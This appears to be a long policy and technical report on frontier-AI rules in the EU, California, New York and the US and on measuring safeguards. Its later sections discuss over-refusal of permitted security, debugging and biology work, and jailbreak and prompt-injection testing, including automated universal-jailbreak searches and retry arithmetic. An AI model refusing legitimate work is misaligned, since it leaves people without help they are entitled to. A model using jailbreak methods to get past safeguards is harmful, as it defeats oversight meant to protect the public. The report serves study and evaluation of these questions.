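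The threshold may need to change as training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would not count as a frontier model. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require much the same documents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had agreed with legislators to change the bill because she thought it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

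From 1 January 2027, developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Large developers will also have to follow the frameworks they publish. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) identifies important additions to the California model in incident response, ownership disclosure, penalties and regulatory oversight.

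When Hochul signed the original bill, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also said penalties for false statements or missing reports would reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both amounts are small for the leading developers.

The choice of regulator may matter more. The New York Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, gains broad authority to write and enforce rules. It could specify what a useful disclosure contains, whereas California's Attorney General has to work with the wording of the statute. Because the department examines how banks manage their suppliers, it would also have good reason to care whether a developer's safety claims are accurate. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments postponed enforcement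 to January 2027, so nobody has yet tested these powers.

### Voluntary testing by the US government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," provides a voluntary framework for letting the government examine powerful models early. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order's aims as working with industry to protect government and private computer systems, preventing adversaries from stealing American technology, and developing advanced AI.

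According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government may have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners." Those partners get early access partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, so the government's 30 days may end some time before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) treats the reduction to 30 days as a concession to business.

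A month gives testers enough time to try many attacks on a safety stack, but the order gives the public no right to see the results. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. When a developer announces that the government tested its model, readers may not be able to learn which version the testers had, how long they spent or what they found. The developer does have a reason to be truthful with the testers, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact can be a crime under general US law.

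The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but a company might hesitate to refuse a voluntary test by a government that can block its product. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. If so, the system is unusual because developers can't look up what they have to prove.

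### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page document:

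- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

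The Accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, since the companies promise to bring in an outside auditor, not just describe their approach to using one. It also covers training, when customers have no access to the model. But it creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the White House announced deadlines for the Accord, which originally had none. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor. The companies are also to announce by that day how they will put technical controls in place. They promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will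 "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

Under these deadlines, a company could hire its auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. The board committee could then meet before the auditor has tested anything. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In early 2027, the claim "we have hired an independent safety auditor" may therefore be accurate but provide almost no evidence about the safeguards.

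Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could choose easy standards, pass an honest audit against them and announce the result. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the announced commitments do not include sharing the findings with the government or the public.

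The Accord is voluntary, but a company that publicly and falsely claims to follow it could still break other laws. For example, if a large developer falsely announced that its auditor had approved its protections against biological weapons, California could treat this as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

### Consumer-protection law

State consumer-protection laws are older and broader than any of these rules. They generally prohibit deceptive claims about products, including chatbots, and have no threshold for computing power. In many states, the attorney general does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

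Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

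The states' allegations are unproven, and OpenAI's answer does not settle them, because protections that lead the industry can still fail a particular child. The states have to identify what OpenAI claimed and show that it was misleading. A terrible conversation is evidence that a protection failed, but it does not by itself prove that OpenAI overstated its protections.

The suits concern harms that mostly fall outside SB 53's ban on false statements. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice does not pose a catastrophic risk as California defines it, but an advertisement calling that chatbot safe may still be deceptive. Parents are more likely to have seen such an advertisement than a system card.

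A developer can reduce its legal risk by making narrower claims. OpenAI's overview for GPT-6 Astra compares the model's answers in high-risk conversations with its predecessor's, which is easier to defend than a promise that the answers are safe. Publishing known failures also helps, but a caveat deep in a long technical document may not make up for a misleading headline, because the usual test for deceptive advertising is the overall impression on an ordinary customer.

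These laws usually don't require a safety report before launch. But attorneys general can demand documents when they investigate, and both sides can demand them once a lawsuit begins. A state could ask for internal test results, complaints and drafts of the launch post, then compare what staff knew with what the company told customers. This could be the most thorough check of a safety claim, although it usually happens after people say they have been harmed.

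### The demands compared

| Authority | Evidence demanded | Who sees it | Consequence of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission: AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documentation, red-teaming results and incident reports; Model Reports from companies that signed the Code; access to the model if the Commission evaluates it | Mainly the AI Office; the public gets the training-data summary and some summaries of risk documents | For false or misleading answers to a formal request, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
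| California: SB 53 | A risk framework, a report with each frontier model, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | The public sees the framework and model reports; the Office of Emergency Services receives the rest | For large developers, up to $1 million per violation, with a good-faith defence; only the Attorney General can sue |
| New York: RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Risk documents, filed disclosures and incident reports | The public sees the risk documents; the state receives the filings and incident reports | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
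| US government: June 2026 order | Voluntary early access to the model | Federal testers | Possible prosecution under general law for knowingly lying to a federal agency |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and board oversight, all by voluntary promise | The company's board committee | No legal penalty under the Accord; a false public claim may break state law |
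| State attorneys general: consumer-protection law | Documents and testimony relevant to an investigation or lawsuit | Investigators and the court; the public sees what enters the open record | Court orders and financial penalties, which vary by state |

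## How much useful work the protections block

Regulators ask mostly about harm that gets past a developer's protections, while users more often complain that the protections block harmless work. A developer can usually reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other, so a figure for one means little without a figure for the other.

### How a threshold works

A classifier gives each request a score, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. A request for a birthday poem scores close to 0 and a request for ransomware close to 1. A request to check whether a server flaw is exploitable falls somewhere between, because a defender and an attacker might both send it. A developer enlarges its safety margin by lowering the threshold, which blocks more of these in-between requests.

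A classifier's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful requests it lets through. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks.

Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. After the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier catches 99.5% and wrongly flags 2%.

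| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 99 | 99.5 on average |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 0.5 on average |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 5,000 | About 20,000 |
| Share of all blocks that are mistakes | 98% | 99.5% |

Even with the narrow margin, nearly everyone who gets blocked has done nothing wrong. For every two million requests, the wide margin blocks one more harmful request and 30,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if the harmful request would have helped someone make a nerve agent, but absurd if it would have produced a spam email. These numbers are invented, but the last few harmful requests are generally the hardest to catch without blocking harmless ones, because they look the most like ordinary requests.

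Published rates also depend on what the developer counts. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request can be much lower. If every session had 20 requests and the classifiers flagged 0.25% of requests at random, they would interrupt about 4.9% of sessions (1 − 0.9975²⁰). As The Hacker News (2026) notes, the 5% also includes correct blocks, so false positives must affect fewer sessions than that. But because the figure is an average over all users, a security engineer may trigger a classifier every day while a lawyer who drafts contracts with Fable may never trigger one.

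### Fable 5's enlarged margin

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier launch, and said it knew users would find this frustrating. After the model returned to the market in July, Anthropic published a four-category list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
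| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" as safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

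The second row affects how to interpret any false-positive rate. Anthropic accepts that penetration testing is part of security professionals' daily work, but blocks it anyway. When the classifier stops a professional tester from doing legitimate work, Anthropic's definition doesn't count that as a false positive. A developer can therefore report few false positives while blocking a lot of valuable work, if its policy is to block that work.

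The rule on finding flaws is also difficult to apply. Anthropic wants to block only the discoveries that other widely available models could not make, but a classifier often cannot predict how hard a flaw is to find before someone has found it. The rule should also block less as other models improve, so Anthropic may need to allow work in December that it blocked in June.

In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. The company admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Debugging is on the benign list, so the fix made the classifiers interfere more with work that Anthropic says they should leave alone.

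Anthropic has since loosened the protections in two areas. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic reported that it had rewritten the rules the biology classifier learns from, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. About 85% fewer biology requests then fell back to a weaker model. People asking about lab results or symptoms should notice the difference, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. It said it had checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests, but it did not publish how often the classifier missed them before or after the change.

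The cybersecurity change came with the next version. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop comes from a new policy that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws but not to write exploits for them. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim because an intervention can be a correct block. Neither description shows how much better the classifier has become at telling attackers from defenders.

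### The "safety penalty" and the developers' reply

In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the burden that model refusals place on defenders. He describes analysts who ask a model to unscramble malware during an attack, get a refusal, and go back to doing the work by hand. His main example is Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked in July. When its staff tried to investigate the break-in, their usual cloud model refused the forensic request. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed their response. Hugging Face could switch because hosting such models is its business, and Bianco doubts that most companies could do the same in the middle of a crisis.

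He argues that attackers avoid the penalty. They can choose a model with few restrictions or remove the safety training from one they have downloaded. Defenders used to tolerate refusals because the leading cloud models were far better than the alternatives, but he thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability.

Bianco describes one case in detail but gives no refusal rates, and his employer sells security products. The case is still strong because incident response and malware analysis are both on Anthropic's own list of harmless work, though he does not name the model that refused. Whether his argument about attackers holds depends on the task. If an open-weight model can take apart ordinary malware, blocking that work on a leading model protects almost nobody. But GPT-6 Astra solved far more of an outside lab's hacking challenges than its predecessor did, so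 a model some months behind may lack much of the most dangerous ability, and restrictions on work at that level do deny attackers something.

In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the Estonian developer ./techtipsy says he asked Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it from making the repair. Fixing an identified flaw is also on Anthropic's harmless list, so if his account is complete, this was a clear false positive. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to prove that the flaw was real, fix it and confirm the repair. He also wants to know whether published attack code would work against his services, which is closer to the exploit work that Anthropic blocks on purpose.

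Anthropic replies that the wide margin made a general release possible. For biology, it says the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. This defence is reasonable but limited. A biologist whose questions went to Claude Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing, since Opus 4.8 was already available, and a novelist or an accountant gained a better model. But the argument is weaker for a permanent restriction than for a temporary one, and it assumes that the only alternative to a crude margin was a delay. It also doesn't address the problem of a security team that built its procedures around a cloud model and then finds that the newest version refuses more.

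### What better classifiers can do

Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests can reduce both. The best-documented attempt to build one is Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from examples generated from written rules. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company's first prototype resisted attacks but refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power to run. The research paper of the same name (2025) describes an improved version that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

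*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes to Anthropic's classifiers. The first replaced the separate check on the user's request with a classifier that reads the request and answer together for more context. The second put a classifier that uses little compute in front of one that uses more. The third made the first stage a probe of the model's activations, the arrangement that Fable 5 later used. A false alarm from the probe uses some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal, so Anthropic can tolerate many of them. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of the total. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received.

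| System | Refusal rate on real traffic | Computing cost, with the older design set at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 100 |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier followed by an expensive one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with the probe | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system saves a lot of computing power. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the computing power needed, which fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is roughly 0.8%. The final system also did best against attackers in the company's own red-teaming.

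The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 2026 refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a fall of almost nine-tenths. But when they rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the fall about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 2025 figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations. It is the share of conversations refused, while the 2026 figure is the share of queries refused, and a conversation with several queries has several chances to trigger a block.

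An average over all traffic can also hide a problem for specialists. Used alone, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, even when all were set to refuse the same share of ordinary chats.

These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a narrow subject that few people have reason to ask about in detail. In much of cybersecurity, however, a defender and an attacker may type the same words and need the same answer, so no classifier can tell them apart from the words alone. Anthropic published the new method in January 2026 and still gave Fable 5 its largest margin ever five months later.

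### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

A developer can also make each false positive less disruptive, as Anthropic does when it passes Fable's blocked requests to an Opus model. OpenAI's models sometimes do something similar within a single answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.5 declines to write an attack for a published flaw but offers to build a scanner that finds affected software.

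The Fable 5.1 launch post contains an unusually direct measure of how much useful work safeguards still prevent, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though an Opus model took over the tasks that the safeguards interrupted. If none of the gap is due to chance, the stricter safeguards prevented success on about one in twelve of the tasks that Fable 5.1 would otherwise have completed. That is a large share for a general programming test, though such tests may include more security work than most programmers do.

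Rerouting doesn't always preserve useful work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, no weaker model took over when Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened, and it scored zero on those tasks. The weaker model may also refuse, as the Estonian developer complains. And rerouting is safe only while the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, so a developer that improves that model may eventually have to restrict it too.

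### Trusted access

If the words of a request cannot reveal the user's purpose, the developer can check the user. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels:

- **GPT-5.5 by default** has the standard safeguards.
- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber** gives approved defenders fewer refusals for work such as malware analysis, secure code review and checking that a patch works.
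- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** is for specialised, authorised work such as penetration testing, with stronger checks on the user.

The levels differ more in what they permit than in how capable the models are. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive. Approved users need a login method that resists phishing, because anyone who stole an account would get the same permissions. The middle level still blocks requests to steal credentials or attack other people's systems.

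OpenAI measured how much legitimate work Astra's standard safeguards prevent. Under them, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is serious. With a form of trusted access called Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For authorised simulated attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra is therefore of little use for this work without special access. In a separate test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%, which OpenAI presents as a sign that the access stays within its intended scope.

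Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also has three levels, each with its own conditions.

| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | 75 |
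| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government | 25 |

Applying for this access takes time and paperwork, and applicants give up some privacy. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, which Anthropic says an outside company, Persona, collects and holds. Organisations must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest level of access no longer allows long-lived keys. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. An organisation's approval covers only work on its own systems, and it must apply again for each service it sells. A security company cannot yet get approval for a product that lets customers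 prompt the model directly. Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals for permitted work.

The Estonian developer objects to the ID check, the two-day wait and the loss of any exemption from data retention. He is right about the ID check, but his complaint about retention is too broad, because organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can keep it for internal use. The wait is tolerable for a planned project but would be far too long for a company that first encounters a refusal during an attack, so companies that might need access should apply in advance.

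The earlier arithmetic shows why vetting users can be worth this trouble. Suppose only one in a million requests from vetted users is harmful, compared with 100 in a million from the general public. Moving from the narrow margin to the wide one still blocks about 15,000 more harmless requests per million, but it stops only 0.005 more harmful ones on average. That is three million harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped, compared with 30,000 for the general public. The developer can therefore loosen the threshold for vetted users without improving its classifier. This reasoning fails if attackers can get vetted or take over vetted users' accounts.

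### Does Astra reduce both errors?

OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" for Astra, which would show that a developer can escape the trade-off if it held everywhere. OpenAI supports the claim with a chart of its general safety tests, but it ran those tests without the classifiers and other protections that customers encounter. The chart is therefore evidence about the model's training rather than the complete system customers use.

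In biology, over-refusal rose in both OpenAI's and SecureBio's tests. In SecureBio's, Astra wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for its predecessor. But it also refused 82.9% of harmful requests, up from 66.2%, so the share it failed to refuse fell by about half.

Those results could come from better judgment, greater caution or both. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, offers a rough way to separate them. It treats the scores of harmful and harmless requests as two bell curves of equal width and measures the distance between their centres, called *d′*:

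*d′* = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves *d′* the same, while a model that distinguishes the two kinds of request better has a higher *d′*. SecureBio's figures give about 2.7 for the predecessor and 2.6 for Astra, a gap small enough to come from rounding. On this test, Astra looks more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. OpenAI's figures are more favourable, with *d′* rising from about 3.9 to 4.9 for the most severe biology requests and from 3.6 to 3.9 for dual-use requests. The bell curves are an assumption and the two organisations used different prompts, so the exact values deserve little weight.

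In cybersecurity, Astra under standard safeguards completed less legitimate exploit work than its predecessor (2.4% compared with 5%). OpenAI's claim does not hold in the two fields where the protections matter most.

### Benchmarks that count both errors

Researchers test over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest has 450 prompts and pairs such requests with similar unsafe ones, so that a model cannot do well by refusing or answering everything. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. A good score is also weak evidence of how a model handles professional work, because a model that answers the question about the frozen program may still refuse to help a penetration tester.

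Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December, alongside its list of enterprise risks. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusals. It draws on five evaluations. Four are adapted from public tests, including OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal. The firm wrote the fifth to test whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques.

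Two models that behave very differently can get the same combined score. Suppose the score is a weighted average in which refusals of harmful requests count twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores (2 × 99 + 80) ÷ 3, or 92.7. A model that refuses 90% and answers 98% also scores 92.7. A school might prefer the first model and a hospital's research department the second, so a buyer needs both rates as well as the combined score.

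The launch charts cover 26 of the 56 models on the firm's list. One chart plots the index against the models' intelligence, which helps identify safety scores that merely follow capability, a problem Ren and colleagues found in older benchmarks. Comparisons between open-weight and proprietary models need care because Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models itself, without any classifiers. This reflects how a determined attacker would use each kind, but it understates the protection when a company runs an open-weight model behind its own classifiers.

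The index so far covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it leaves out the hardest part of the present dispute, which is about requests that have a legitimate use. A developer could score very well on the index and still block every penetration tester who asks for help.

### Figures that would settle the dispute

Developers already hold most of the data that would show whether their margins are too wide. The most useful figures would be:

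- Both error rates for the same version of the whole stack, at several thresholds, so that outsiders could see what a smaller margin would cost.
- Refusals by type of work. An average over all sessions could stay below 5% while most security engineers lose time every day.
- Completed tasks with and without the safeguards, as in the comparisons of Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 and of Astra with and without Daybreak Blue.
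- For each category of blocked work, how much better the model is than the best open-weight alternative. If the answer is "hardly at all," the block mainly burdens defenders.
- The number of people who apply for trusted access, the share who get it and how long they wait.

With these figures, Bianco and Anthropic could still disagree about how many blocked defenders are acceptable for each attack prevented, but they would at least be arguing about the same tradeoff.

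Over-refusal is easier to measure than missed harm. In the example at the start, the narrow margin produced about 5,100 blocks. An auditor who read 500 of them at random would expect to find about 10 harmful requests, which is enough for a decent estimate of how often the classifier is wrong when it blocks. Reading a random sample doesn't work for missed harm, because only one of the roughly 995,000 requests that got through was harmful. Developers therefore have to estimate the miss rate by attacking their own systems, and the estimate depends heavily on how good the attackers are.

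## Whether reported figures predict resistance to attack

When a developer reports blocking 99% of attacks, the figure covers only the prompts in its test. Real attackers write their own prompts, see which ones fail and try again. An accurate figure can therefore be a poor guide to how long the system would resist a persistent attacker.

### Trying again

Suppose a system has a 99% chance of blocking each harmful request, and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that the system blocks all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. After 300 attempts, that chance rises to about 95%.

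Real attempts are rarely independent. If 99 of every 100 test prompts always fail and one always works, an attacker who keeps sending a failing prompt will never succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure may do much better than 63%. The calculation corrects a common misreading of single-try figures, but it doesn't predict how well any particular attacker will do.

The reported success rate of an attack depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. OpenAI estimated that prompt injection succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that is about 0.6% per attempt, so a launch post could accurately say either that the model resisted 99.4% of attempts or that attackers succeeded in about one scenario in twelve.

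If the developer also closes the account after 20 blocked attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to 18%, unless the attacker can open another account. A classifier's block rate doesn't measure this protection.

### Fixed sets wear out

Developers often test new models against known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores for resistance to known prompt injections that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 on a stronger set of similar attacks, aimed at search and at calls to other software, so its perfect score mostly shows that the known attacks were too easy to reveal its remaining weaknesses.

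Retesting old attacks is still worthwhile, because a new model can be vulnerable again to attacks that the developer had blocked. OpenAI did this for Astra and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. The retests show that Astra resists jailbreaks found earlier, but only the new attacks provide evidence about jailbreaks that nobody had found yet.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model's success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI added protections. The 0% result covers only that jailbreak, and outside testers found others.

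Even a carefully defined score can mislead. MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, measures a "Resilience Gap" by comparing a system's share of acceptable answers before and after testers apply publicly known jailbreaks. If one system falls from 99% to 90% and another from 70% to 66%, the second has the smaller gap, although it gives more harmful answers with or without an attack. A buyer therefore needs the percentages before and after the attack as well as the gap.

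### What zero successes can prove

Developers often report that testers found no universal jailbreak, but the number of trials limits what such a result can prove. If each of *n* independent trials succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* failed trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bank that ran 300 clean tests used this rule to conclude that its assistant made false promises in fewer than 1% of conversations.

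Anthropic's January 2026 result is the most impressive report of zero universal jailbreaks so far. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the company's figures of none in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. Testers did find narrower jailbreaks. The rule of three gives an upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 66,000 attempts, or about one per 570 hours of red-teaming.

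Those bounds are probably too optimistic. The testers averaged about 116 attempts an hour, so many attempts must have been automated or small variations on one another. If the attempts amounted to 300 distinct ideas, the bound would be 1% of ideas, a much weaker result. Anthropic has good evidence that its classifiers were hard to beat, but the figure of 198,000 attempts makes that evidence look more precise than it is.

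The bound also applies only to future attackers who resemble the testers. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's testers presumably did not have this technique, and their failed attempts with older ones, however many, could not have measured resistance to it. CNAS says the technique made jailbreaks easier to find again, one month after defenders had appeared to be ahead.

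### What the usual measures hide

Developers and testers use four main measures, each with its own blind spots.

| Measure | What it reports | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of prompts, conversations or tasks in which an attack works | Who chose the attacks, and whether the attacker could adapt and retry |
| Expert hours | The time a skilled team needed to find a universal jailbreak | The team's earlier experience, tools and access, and the hours of people who failed |
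| Cost to an attacker | The money needed to find a working attack, usually for computing | The price of expertise, and the fact that others may copy the attack for nothing |
| Bounty result | Whether outsiders earned a reward for finding a jailbreak | How many skilled people took part, and what they found but did not report |

Bounty results are particularly hard to interpret. Participants in the Claude Fable 5 bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, which could mean that the system was strong or that the best attackers were working on something else. Some people may also find a jailbreak and not report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, so he has direct experience of the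 problem and an interest in fixing it.

People may also disagree about whether someone has found a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes an AI hacker who claimed to have found one shortly after Fable 5's launch, but Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. A count of jailbreaks depends on who decides which claims qualify.

Two developers that both report "no universal jailbreak" may be making different claims, because "universal" has no fixed meaning. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, a winner had to get answers to all eight questions. FAR.AI requires success on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject. OpenAI first asked its hired testers to get prohibited answers on "multiple examples", then tried their attacks on longer tasks. A jailbreak that worked on seven of Anthropic's eight questions would have failed Anthropic's test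 but exceeded FAR.AI's percentage threshold.

### The UK institute's tests

AISI often tests safeguards with the developer's cooperation, and it usually measures how long its experts need to jailbreak the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given in December 2025, Davies (2025) called this a "pretty rough metric." His team at AISI had jailbroken every model it had tried. One model took about 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took over seven hours.

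AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models six months apart and reports a 40-fold difference in expert effort. If these are the same two models, as the figures suggest, the comparison is probably between different tasks. Davies said the team had broken the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes measured how long it took to apply that attack, while the seven hours presumably included the search for a new one. The improvement was real, but a developer could produce part of such a jump just by blocking the best-known public attacks.

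Davies also found large differences within a single model. His team needed about five hours to get past its protections against biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Across developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes most of the progress to deliberate investment in safeguards. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A customer therefore can't assume that a more capable model is much harder to jailbreak, or that a strong result in biology extends to fraud.

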